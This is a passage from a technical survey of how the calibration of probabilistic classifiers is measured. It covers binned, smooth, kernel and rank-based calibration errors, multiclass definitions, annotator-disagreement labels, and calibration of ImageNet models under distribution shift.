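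The Brier score hardly changes, because the jumps in its two parts nearly cancel. The second predictor ranks the inputs correctly, so recalibration could turn 0.51 into 1 and 0.49 into 0. An error of 0.49 is therefore a fair measure of what recalibration would correct. But someone who uses the predictions without recalibrating them makes the same decisions with both predictors, unless their decision threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

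### When a small change causes a jump

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the calibration error is continuous at a predictor exactly when it equals the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities given the inputs. A calibrated predictor meets this condition only if it gives every input its true probability. For example, a calibrated forecaster might say 0.8 on a group of days, half of which have a 95% chance of rain and half 65%. Tiny changes to the forecasts that separate the two kinds of day raise the calibration error on those days from 0 to 0.15. Tiny random changes unrelated to the weather have almost no effect.

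If there are finitely many inputs, a jump also requires at least two of them to have exactly the same prediction. This is unlikely for a neural network, which, as Błasiok and colleagues point out, probably gives every individual a slightly different prediction. But the calibration error is still not easy to interpret, because it then compares each prediction with the true probability for that one individual, as it does for the second predictor above.

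### No estimator works for every curve

A test set usually contains each stated probability only once, so any estimator has to combine cases with different predictions. That works only if the calibration curve does not change too much between those predictions. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, cite a proof by Lee, Huang and colleagues that continuity of the curve is not enough.

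To see why, suppose the predictions are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and compare two possible worlds. In the first, the predictor is calibrated. In the second, we divide the range into a trillion strips and decide at random whether the event always or never happens in each one, with the probability of "always" equal to the predicted value there. The calibration error in the second world is about 0.5. But a test set of 10,000 cases will almost certainly have no two predictions in the same strip, so its outcomes look like coin tosses in both worlds. The argument still holds if we join the strips with very steep slopes, which makes the event's probability a continuous function of the prediction.

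The squared calibration error is 0 in the first world and about 0.25 in the second, so any estimator's average result is off by at least about 0.125 in one of them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* adapts the general limit from Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates. If the predictions cover an interval around c, any estimator's worst-case error is at least c(1 − c)/2 for every sample size.

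With enough data, each strip for any single curve would contain many cases, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proves that its estimator converges for every fixed predictor. But no single sample size is sufficient for all curves. Ciosek and colleagues describe Lee's result as holding "even with infinite data", which is misleading for any single curve.

### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

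One alternative is to measure the distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues define as the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the predictor calibrated. For predictions of 0.51 and 0.49, changing both to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is 0.01. This distance shrinks to zero as ε does. It is never larger than the true calibration error, because replacing each prediction with the height of the calibration curve at that prediction always gives a calibrated predictor.

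Predictions and outcomes alone do not determine this distance. Suppose a forecaster says 0.4 on 500 days and 0.6 on another 500, and it rains on 250 days in each group. If the forecaster's information only separates two kinds of day, each with a 50% chance of rain, the only calibrated forecast is 0.5 every day, at a distance of 0.1. But if the available information determines the weather exactly, we can get a closer calibrated forecast by moving 50 rainy days from 0.4 to 0.6 and 50 dry days from 0.6 to 0.4. It then rains on 200 of the 500 days at 0.4 and on 300 of the 500 at 0.6. This changes 100 of the 1,000 forecasts by 0.2 each, so the distance is at most 0.02.

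Błasiok and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable. A measure based only on predictions and outcomes can at best determine the distance up to a square, so a value of 0.01 may mean a distance of about 0.01 or about 0.1.

Using the inputs as well is rarely practical. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large problems, although an efficient approximation exists if the outcome probabilities are known. The number of cases needed to estimate the distance from data grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs.

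### Smooth calibration error

A betting game leads to a measure that is easier to compute. In the game, a contract costs the stated probability and pays 1 if the event happens. For each case, a bettor who sees only the price may buy or sell up to one contract. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove a result that amounts to saying that the true calibration error is the average profit of the best betting strategy. Against the second predictor, the bettor buys at 0.51 and sells at 0.49, making a profit of 0.49 every time.

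Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, is restricted to strategies in which the number of contracts changes no faster than the price. The bettor can then hold at most 0.02 more contracts at 0.51 than at 0.49, and the average profit falls to 0.0049. Up to constant factors, smooth calibration error is at most the distance from calibration and at least its square, which is the best possible guarantee for a measure of this kind.

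Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a calibration measure should have. It should keep predictions useful for decisions, be efficient to estimate, change little when the predictions change little, and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. Smooth calibration error has the first three, while the true calibration error has only the first. But a smooth calibration error of 0.0049 is harder to explain to a user than an average gap between prediction and frequency.

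Anyone who wants to keep using bins can shift all the edges by a random amount and add the average bin width to the binned calibration error, as Błasiok and colleagues recommend. The total is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but it can be loose. With 15 bins, the added width alone is 6.7 percentage points, more than five times the ECE of ResNet-110 after temperature scaling.

Kernel smoothing removes the bin edges. Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed a smoothed calibration error and a matching reliability diagram in 2023. At each stated probability, the method averages the differences between outcome and prediction over cases with similar predictions, giving closer ones more weight. The errors at 0.49 and 0.51 then largely cancel if the kernel is much wider than the gap between those predictions. The kernel's width replaces the bin width, and errors of opposite sign within that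 width still cancel, as they do in a bin.

### Adding up the differences

In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the cases by predicted probability and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the number of cases. This requires neither bins nor kernels. If the model is calibrated, the total fluctuates randomly around zero, so a large departure from zero is evidence of miscalibration.

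In the two-input example, the running total falls steadily to about −0.245 over the cases predicted at 0.49, then climbs back to zero. With 1,000 cases, the running total for a calibrated predictor with probabilities near 0.5 would go beyond 0.035 in either direction only about one time in twenty, so the test easily detects the second predictor. But the test statistic jumps just as the calibration error does, because if both predictions are exactly 0.5, the two kinds of case are mixed together and the total stays near zero.

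Ciosek and colleagues object that the statistic is hard to interpret and suited only to testing for perfect calibration. The objection seems too strong when the errors all have the same sign. If a model's confidence is two percentage points too high everywhere, the running total ends near −0.02, and its size equals the calibration error. The statistic is much less useful when errors alternate in sign. If the calibration curve switches between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the diagonal, 25 times each at equal intervals, the expected running total never gets further than 0.004 from zero. Chance variation would hide a movement that small even with 10,000 cases.

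### Guaranteed upper bounds

A developer may need to certify that the calibration error is below some limit. Ciosek and colleagues offer two ways to do this for yes-or-no events, both valid at any sample size.

The first assumes a limit V on the curve's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. For a curve that never falls, V is at most 1. The method fits a step function to part of the data, with a penalty for each rise or fall, and uses the rest to measure the average distance between the predictions and the fitted curve. It then adds large allowances for fitting error and chance. With V = 1 and 95% confidence, the allowance for fitting error alone is about 8 percentage points for a million cases and nearly 5 for ten million.

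The second method changes the classifier so that it needs no assumption about the calibration curve. It replaces each output with a random value close to it, which mixes cases with slightly different predictions. If h is the scale of the random change, the slope of the new curve is at most 1/(2h). Ciosek and colleagues use h = 1/64, so the slope is at most 32. A kernel smoother can then estimate the curve with a known margin of error.

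Ciosek and colleagues tested randomised outputs on classifiers for film reviews, spam and photographs of animals or vehicles, trained with a loss that allowed for the random changes. At h = 1/64, randomising hardly affected discrimination, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, although each test set had only 500 cases. Randomising can slightly worsen calibration. A predictor that correctly gives 0.5 to every case would acquire a calibration error of about 1.8 percentage points, because its outputs would vary randomly. The guarantee applies only to the randomised classifier.

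On simulated data, the second method needed about ten million cases to bring the upper bound within about 0.02 of the true error. In theory, this margin shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, which suggests a margin of about 0.2 for 10,000 cases. The method also gave the lowest upper bounds on four real datasets of reviews, comments and web addresses. Both methods could suit a company with millions of labelled cases, but on a typical test set their bounds are too loose to be much use.

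### Comparing neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber propose a simpler estimate of the squared calibration error, rankECE, in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. Suppose we could observe two independent outcomes with the same stated probability. For each, take the outcome minus the prediction, and multiply the two differences. Chance errors are independent and average out, so the expected product is the squared gap between prediction and frequency. As exact repeats are rare, rankECE uses neighbours:

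1. Sort the cases by stated probability.
2. Subtract each prediction from its outcome.
3. Multiply each difference by the next one.
4. Add the products and divide by the number of cases.

For the six made-up days in the section on solar flares, the differences are −0.10, 0.80, −0.35, −0.45, 0.40 and −0.80. The products of neighboring differences add up to −0.70, and dividing by six gives a rankECE of −0.117. A negative value is not evidence of miscalibration.

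On average, rankECE is never above the squared calibration error and falls below it by at most (W + 1)/n, where W is the total variation of the gap between curve and diagonal. Chatterjee and Barber illustrate this with a curve that alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the diagonal, giving a squared error of 0.04. With 100 such cycles, a ten-bin estimate is at most 0.004 even with unlimited data, while rankECE is at least 0.032 on average with 10,000 cases.

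They also tested four published sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews and compared the results with an estimate from 50,000 reviews. Averaged over 100 samples, rankECE was closer to the 50,000-review estimate than ordinary binned estimates were for all four classifiers. Using ten fixed bins gave good estimates for two classifiers and poor ones for the other two. As a test for perfect calibration, rankECE detected simulated miscalibration about as often as the better of two kernel-based tests, and took 0.025 milliseconds for 500 cases instead of about 60 milliseconds.

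These averages don't show how noisy rankECE is. If a calibrated model's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.0018 with 10,000 cases, compared with about 0.0001 for the previous section's debiased estimator with 15 bins. A model whose predictions are off by two percentage points everywhere has a squared calibration error of 0.0004, which is four standard deviations for the debiased estimator but far too small for rankECE to detect. Comparing neighbouring pairs helps find rapid changes in the curve, but wide bins are much better for finding small errors that persist over a long range.

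Using rankECE does not remove the jump either. In the two-input example, nearly every product is 0.49², so rankECE is about 0.24 for the second predictor and about 0 for the first.

### How much the jump matters in practice

Chidambaram and colleagues suspect that real classifiers rarely show this behaviour, because training and data are noisy. To check, they add random noise to the logits before calculating the calibration error. The resulting measure provably has no jumps, and in the two-input example it stays near zero unless the noise is very large. If binned ECE depended on where the bin edges happened to fall, the two measures should give different values.

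For three networks each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, binned ECE was nearly the same for any number of bins from 1 to 100 and stayed close to its noisy version. The choice of bins did not affect which network looked best calibrated. On ImageNet, binned ECE, the noisy version and Błasiok and Nakkiran's smoothed error were nearly identical for all the networks tested.

This is good evidence that the reported figures are stable, but weaker evidence that they are correct. All three measures average over nearby predictions, so they would all miss a curve that oscillates rapidly. On CIFAR, a single bin gave almost the same result as 100. A single bin measures only the difference between average confidence and accuracy, where errors of opposite sign cancel, so the errors must have had mostly the same sign. After recalibration, the remaining errors are smaller and more likely to differ in sign, so the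 choice of bins may matter more.

In later simulations by Ciosek and colleagues, binned ECE did very well for three calibration curves but failed completely for a fourth, where more data did not reduce its error. Chatterjee and Barber argue that standard classifiers typically have smooth or rising curves. A rising curve makes estimation possible, but it doesn't rule out a jump in calibration error. In the two-input example, the curve rises from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, and this slope of 50 makes binning unreliable.

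Such slopes are most likely when a model gives many different inputs almost the same probability, as histogram binning does by design. Suppose it assigns 0.8 to a group of images whose true chances of being correctly classified range evenly from 0.7 to 0.9. If a developer adds or subtracts a millionth to preserve the original order, the true calibration error for this group rises from 0 to 0.05. Ten equal bins have an edge at 0.8, which could split the group in half and raise its binned ECE to 0.05 as well. Moving the edges slightly would put the group back in one bin and return its binned ECE to nearly 0, revealing how much the result depends on where the edges fall.

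## A three-class predictor: several meanings of calibrated, and labels that people dispute

For a yes-or-no event, one probability determines the other, but a prediction for three or more classes contains several probabilities, and some can be right while others are wrong. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera system reports a 90% chance that no living creature is ahead. The other 10% may be for a person or an animal, and the car might have to drive differently in the two cases. Binned ECE treats them alike because the 90% is the only probability it uses.

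### The top class, every class and the whole vector

For more than two classes, researchers use three main definitions of calibration:

- Top-class calibration: of all predictions with the same confidence, the share that is correct equals that confidence.
- Class-wise calibration: for every class, if we collect the cases in which it has the same stated probability, the class occurs with that frequency.
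- Full-vector calibration: if we collect the cases with the same complete list of probabilities, every class occurs with its stated frequency.

Papers use different names for the same kind of calibration. Guo and colleagues called top-class calibration "perfect calibration", while other papers call it confidence calibration. Full-vector calibration is also called strong, canonical or auto-calibration, as Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) note in *Hierarchies of Calibration*.

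Suppose a forecaster says every day that the chances of dry weather, rain and snow are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top class is dry weather, which occurs on 60% of days, so the forecaster has top-class calibration. But the probability of rain is 0.2 too high and the probability of snow is 0.2 too low. A town that relied on these forecasts would plan for a third as many snow days as it actually gets.

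A second forecaster varies the predictions, using all six orderings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 equally often:

| Prediction (dry, rain, snow) | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.10, 0.65, 0.25 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.55 |

When this varying forecaster gives dry weather a probability of 0.6, it is dry on 65% of the days in one row and 55% in another, which averages 60%. The same holds for every class and every stated probability, so the forecaster has class-wise calibration. But none of the six vectors matches the true frequencies, and this mismatch can lose money when a decision depends on two classes at once. Suppose a bet pays 1 euro if it is dry, costs 1 euro if it snows, and has a fee of 0.25 euros. At a forecast of (0.6,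 0.1, 0.3), the expected profit appears to be 0.05 euros, but the true frequencies give an expected loss of 0.05 euros.

### Class-wise calibration does not always cover the top class

In these two examples, each definition is stronger than the one before. Full-vector calibration always implies the other two, but Resin and colleagues note that class-wise calibration does not imply top-class calibration in general. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the exceptions as rare. The following exception has three types of prediction that occur equally often. Within each type, every class is equally often in first, second and third place.

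| Stated probabilities | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 |

A class with a stated probability of 0.40 occurs 50% of the time in the first row and 30% in the second, so 0.40 is right on average. The other stated probabilities are also right on average. But 0.40 is the top probability only in the first row, where the prediction is correct 50% of the time. This mismatch cannot happen if the top probability is always above one half, because a class with a probability above one half is always the top class.

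A classifier can be top-class calibrated even if its confidence is wrong for individual classes. Suppose it is right on 90% of the photographs it calls "cat" with 80% confidence, and on 70% of those it calls "dog" with 80% confidence. If the two groups are the same size, the errors cancel. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) therefore proposes checking confidence separately for each predicted class. Top-class calibration also doesn't guarantee that the predicted class is the most likely one. Resin and colleagues give the example of a constant prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The 0.4 confidence in the first class is correct, but the second class is more common.

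They suggest three checks as a practical compromise: a reliability diagram for the top class, a comparison of average predictions with overall class frequencies, and a table of predicted against actual classes. The table shows whether the predicted class is usually the most common one. The comparison of averages would immediately detect the constant forecaster, but the varying forecaster would pass all three checks.

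### Too many bins

To check the full vector with bins, we have to divide the space of all possible probability vectors. With three classes, splitting the first two probabilities into ten intervals each gives 55 bins, since the probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. The same method gives 48,620 bins for ten classes and about four trillion for a hundred. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes but only 10,000 test images, so nearly all the bins would be empty.

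One can merge classes instead. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* sorts the ten CIFAR-10 classes into three groups and draws a two-dimensional reliability diagram, in which an arrow for each bin runs from the average prediction to the observed frequencies. A calibrated classifier stays calibrated after any merging, so long arrows are evidence of miscalibration if the bins contain enough images. Short arrows are only weak evidence of calibration, because merging hides errors within a group. For example, merging any two of the three weather classes would make the varying forecaster look calibrated.

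Class-wise ECE is easier to compute because it needs only one set of bins per class, but its size is misleading. It is usually the average of the errors for all K classes, and these errors sum to at most 2, so the average cannot exceed 2/K. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the worst possible value is 0.2%.

### Comparing pairs of cases

Kernel calibration errors, which Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) introduced in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, need no bins. The idea resembles rankECE from the previous section, which multiplies the errors of neighbouring predictions. Probability vectors have no natural order in which to find neighbours, so the kernel method compares all pairs:

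1. For each case, write the outcome as a list with 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, and subtract the predicted probabilities.
2. For each pair of cases, multiply the two lists class by class and add up the products.
3. Multiply the result by a weight, called the kernel, that is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. A common choice is exp(−d/ν), where d is the distance between the two vectors and ν sets the width.
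4. Average over all pairs.

As with rankECE, chance errors average out, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the squared kernel calibration error. With a suitable kernel, this error is zero only if the full vector is calibrated.

For the constant forecaster, every pair has the same prediction and the expected result is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. For the varying forecaster, it is about 0.0008 if ν is 0.1 and 0.0004 if ν is 1. The error therefore depends on the kernel's width and has no natural unit, so Widmann and colleagues recommend using it mainly as a test statistic. In their simulations with test sets of 250 predictions for ten classes, a test based on all pairs gave about the intended number of false alarms and usually detected the miscalibrated models, while a resampling test based on binned ECE rejected the calibrated model too often. The bias of binned ECE also grew with the number of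 classes. The same team later extended the method to regression in *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022).

### Two kernel errors under changed brightness

The kernel error also depends on how often two random days have similar predictions. The varying forecaster's squared error is 0.005 for each of the six vectors, but two random days share the same vector only one time in six, so the kernel error is about 0.005/6, or 0.0008. A forecaster who made errors of the same size with only two vectors would therefore get a larger kernel error.

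Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, consider this a flaw when comparing models. They call the existing measure the joint kernel error, because it compares the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes with what it would be if the predictions were right. Their alternative, the conditional kernel error, estimates how the outcome frequencies depend on the predicted vector and then measures how far this function is from the calibrated one, so the result depends much less on how often each vector occurs.

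They tested both on a ResNet and a vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose brightness they changed in steps from −50% to +50%. The conditional error hardly changed and was always lower for the vision transformer. Which network had the lower joint error depended on the brightness level. They could not estimate a binned ECE for the full vector because there were far too many bins.

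The stability is an advantage only if the true miscalibration also stayed the same, which Moskvichev and Sejdinovic expected but did not show. Their simulated example suggests a more basic objection. At x = 0, the stated and true probabilities are both 50%, but at x = 0.5 the stated probability is 92% and the true one is 62%. If more inputs lie near 0.5 than before, users get worse probabilities, and a measure that stays constant does not reflect this. The conditional error seems better suited to judging which network has the better relationship between predictions and outcomes, and the joint error to judging how well a network does on the inputs it receives.

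The conditional error did better on small samples. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, all the measures ranked three networks and a constant prediction in the same order. On random samples of 500 images, the conditional error reproduced that order in 70% of 1,000 trials, while the joint error did so in only a little over half.

### Calibration errors from proper scores

The miscalibration term of a proper score is the loss that perfect recalibration would remove, and it also measures errors in the full probability vector. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, extend this term to outcomes of any kind and call it a proper calibration error. If the score is strictly proper, the error is zero only when the full vector is calibrated.

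| Measure | Constant forecaster | Varying forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Class-wise calibration error, average over classes | 0.133 | 0 |
| Proper calibration error, Brier score | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Proper calibration error, NLL | 0.220 | 0.006 |

The true class frequencies are unknown, so the error is still hard to estimate. Gruber and Buettner avoid this problem when measuring how much a recalibration method helps. If the method is one-to-one, meaning that different predictions remain different, it does not change which cases share a prediction. The best score that further recalibration could reach therefore stays the same, and the whole drop in the score is a drop in calibration error. Temperature scaling is one-to-one, so the change in NLL or the Brier score directly measures its effect on a network's calibration, without bins. In their experiments,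 the improvement measured by the Brier score was stable across test set sizes, while the usual calibration errors gave results that varied greatly.

For a single model they offer only an upper bound, the square root of the Brier score, which is far too loose to be useful when the outcomes are uncertain. The varying forecaster has a Brier score of 0.54, so the bound is 0.73, while the true root-mean-square error is 0.07. V-ECE, described in the section on simulated classifiers, gives a much closer estimate. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) adds an estimator of proper calibration errors and a way to choose between estimators.

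Gruber and Buettner also arrange the existing measures in a hierarchy. An error of zero for the full vector implies a class-wise error of zero, which in turn is supposed to imply a top-class error of zero. The 40% predictions above are a counterexample to the second implication. More importantly, they show that zero error on the top-class and class-wise measures doesn't guarantee a small error for the full vector. If a ten-class classifier can output every possible probability vector, there are data on which both of those errors are zero but the root-mean-square distance between its predictions and the true frequencies is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.41.

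### What a majority vote measures

The examples so far have had one correct label per case, but people may disagree about blurred photographs or ambiguous sentences, and datasets usually keep only the majority's choice. Suppose that 70% of annotators call each photograph in a group a wolf and 30% call it a dog. With enough annotators, the majority label is always "wolf". A classifier that predicts "wolf" with 100% confidence is then perfectly calibrated to the majority vote, although a randomly chosen annotator would disagree with it 30% of the time. Calibration to a majority vote compares the classifier's confidence with how often it matches the majority label, regardless of how large the majority is.

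Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, simulated this effect for yes-or-no labels. The label was 1 whenever the true probability was above one half, as if many annotators had voted on it. A model that predicted the true probabilities had a binned ECE of 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases, while an overconfident model had 0.039. SMECE replaces the share of positive labels in each bin with the average of the true probabilities, or of the annotators' vote shares. The first model has a SMECE of 0, and the overconfident model has 0.077.

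Leznik goes too far in blaming yes-or-no outcomes in general, including biopsy results. If 70% of patients with a certain scan have cancer, a model that predicts 70% for those patients has no calibration error against their biopsy results, apart from chance. The problem comes from rounding 70% up to 100%, and biopsy results involve no such rounding.

### Recalibrating to the annotators

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that fitting a temperature to majority labels can worsen calibration against individual annotators' labels. In a simulation with three classes, annotators agreed on two clusters of points and split 70 to 30 on a third. Temperature scaling gave T = 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against the label of a random annotator rose from 6.26% to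 9.64%.

They then used two datasets with many real annotators. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, where annotators judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives ECE against random annotators, averaged over 100 draws of the labels:

| Network and dataset | No scaling | T fitted to majority labels | T fitted to all labels | T fitted to one random label per item |
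|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10H | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.81% |
| RoBERTa, ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| DeBERTa, ChaosNLI | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 3.20% |

More flexible methods fitted to majority labels did no better than temperature scaling, so the labels were the problem. One random label per item works as well as 51 or 100 because its expected NLL equals the NLL against the full set of labels. A developer who cannot afford many annotators can therefore choose one at random to label each item, and evaluate calibration in the usual way. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports a similar result for training. Individual annotators' labels and their full distribution both gave a smoothed ECE of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority labels.

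Tao and colleagues also propose a method that needs only majority labels and estimates annotator disagreement from the network's uncertainty. It reduced the ResNet-50's ECE to 1.57%, but on one set of skin photographs it only reduced ECE from 17.0% to 15.5%. The annotators for the skin photographs were simulated, so those figures are weaker evidence. A network's uncertainty may be only weakly related to what people find ambiguous.

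Comparing a model directly with a few annotators' vote shares adds sampling noise to its measured error. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people consider cyberbullying comments to be, has five labels per comment and notes that even a perfect model could not match them exactly. If the true split is 70 to 30, the squared distance between the perfect prediction and the shares among five annotators averages 0.084. For a prediction of 90 to 10, it averages 0.164. The perfect prediction still scores better on average, but about half of the other prediction's error is sampling noise. In the same study, recalibration recovered most of the annotators' label distribution.

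Recalibration is worse at identifying which items people dispute. After temperature scaling to majority labels, the gap between confidence and the share of annotators who chose the predicted class averaged 19 to 25 percentage points on ChaosNLI. The binned ECE was roughly half as large because errors on different items cancel within a bin. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds that a few annotators per item are enough to train a model whose predictions match the label distributions well, but ranking the items by how much people disagree requires many. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the majority label to the other classes, achieved a similar match without extra annotators, but no amount of smoothing reproduced the ranking.

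## ImageNet classifiers old and new: calibration on clean and on altered images

Most calibration results so far come from test images of the same kind as the training images. Once a classifier is in use, the camera, the weather or the range of objects may change. Researchers call this distribution shift, and it raises the question of whether a classifier that is well calibrated on one test set will be well calibrated on another.

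*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced a new ImageNet test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers made more errors on the new images, but their ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

The order is less stable for calibration. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared 6,466 small network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. A design's rank by ECE on CIFAR-10 was only weakly correlated with its rank on CIFAR-100 and uncorrelated with its rank on ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ranks was negative. Each design was trained separately on each dataset, so these results apply to designs rather than to individual trained networks. The studies below keep a trained network fixed and change only the images.

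### Three altered versions of ImageNet

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. They fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as pixelation). Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Four extra types are available for further experiments. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network performs on changes it has not been trained on.

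The photographs and labels stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the corruption. An average over all corruption types gives frosted glass as much weight as poor lighting, although one may be far more common than the other in real photographs.

ImageNet-V2 is the newly collected test set mentioned above, with 10,000 images. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, which *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) selected because they are hard to classify. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), a ResNet-50 classified a large number of photographs, and the researchers kept only those it got wrong with high confidence. This selection makes that ResNet-50 extremely overconfident on ImageNet-A, and it probably affects similar networks too. ImageNet-A is a fairer test for networks that differ more from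 that ResNet-50.

### Comparing methods as severity rises

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. For ImageNet they used a 50-layer ResNet and 80 corrupted test sets, from 16 types of corruption at five severities. They fitted temperature scaling on clean held-out images. The dropout method averages 128 predictions, each with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the ensemble averages ten separately trained networks. These are the median results over the corrupted test sets:

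| Method | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.2% | 0.733 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 0.726 | 2.837 |
| Dropout | 4.3% | 0.754 | 3.046 |
| Ensemble | 3.2% | 0.667 | 2.446 |

The ensemble is best on all three measures. Dropout more than halves the single network's ECE but has a worse Brier score and NLL, probably because it separates the classes less well.

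Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as corruption became more severe, but at different rates. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was better calibrated than the ensemble under mild corruption but much worse under severe corruption. The 25th percentile of ECE, which mostly reflects mild corruptions, was 2.2% for temperature scaling and 3.1% for the ensemble. The 75th percentile was 18.0% for temperature scaling and 11.0% for the ensemble.

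The ranking of methods also depended on the dataset. Variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each of the network's weights, had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set of handwritten digits. It had by far the best Brier score when Ovadia and colleagues strongly rotated or moved the digits, but they struggled to get it to work on ImageNet at all.

### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer

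Two years later, Minderer and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including two new designs without convolutions: vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which consists entirely of fully connected layers. Both were among the most accurate and best-calibrated families. On clean images, one vision transformer had a classification error of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, and a larger one had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%.

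On ImageNet-C, ECE rose more slowly with corruption severity for these two families than for the others, both before and after temperature scaling. Larger networks tended to have a slightly higher ECE on clean images, but their ECE also rose more slowly with severity. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and a collection of drawings and sculptures, the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and ECE were largely the same as on clean images.

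This does not contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who mostly compared ways of getting probabilities from the same network design. Minderer and colleagues compared networks that differed much more in design and training, and the effects of these larger differences persisted better on new images.

The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was unusual in that its ECE fell as the corruption became more severe. These networks were underconfident on clean images, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied.

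### An ECE that improves as accuracy falls

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin Transformer). On clean ImageNet photographs, the recent networks were more accurate but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the vision transformer. The recent networks were underconfident, whereas earlier studies had mostly found overconfidence. If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 76.8%.

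As corruption severity on ImageNet-C increased, all six networks became less accurate, and ECE rose for the older networks but fell for the recent ones. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent ones.

As a made-up example of how this happens, suppose a network gives every prediction a confidence of 70% but is right 80% of the time on clean images. Recalibrating it on clean images raises its confidence to 80%. Corruption then lowers its accuracy but leaves its confidence unchanged. The Brier score and NLL in the table treat "the predicted class is correct" as a yes-or-no event.

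| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.526 |
| 70% | 70% | 0% | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 60% | 70% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.696 |
| 80% | 80% (recalibrated) | 0% | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 80% (recalibrated) | 10% | 0.22 | 0.639 |
| 60% | 80% (recalibrated) | 20% | 0.28 | 0.778 |

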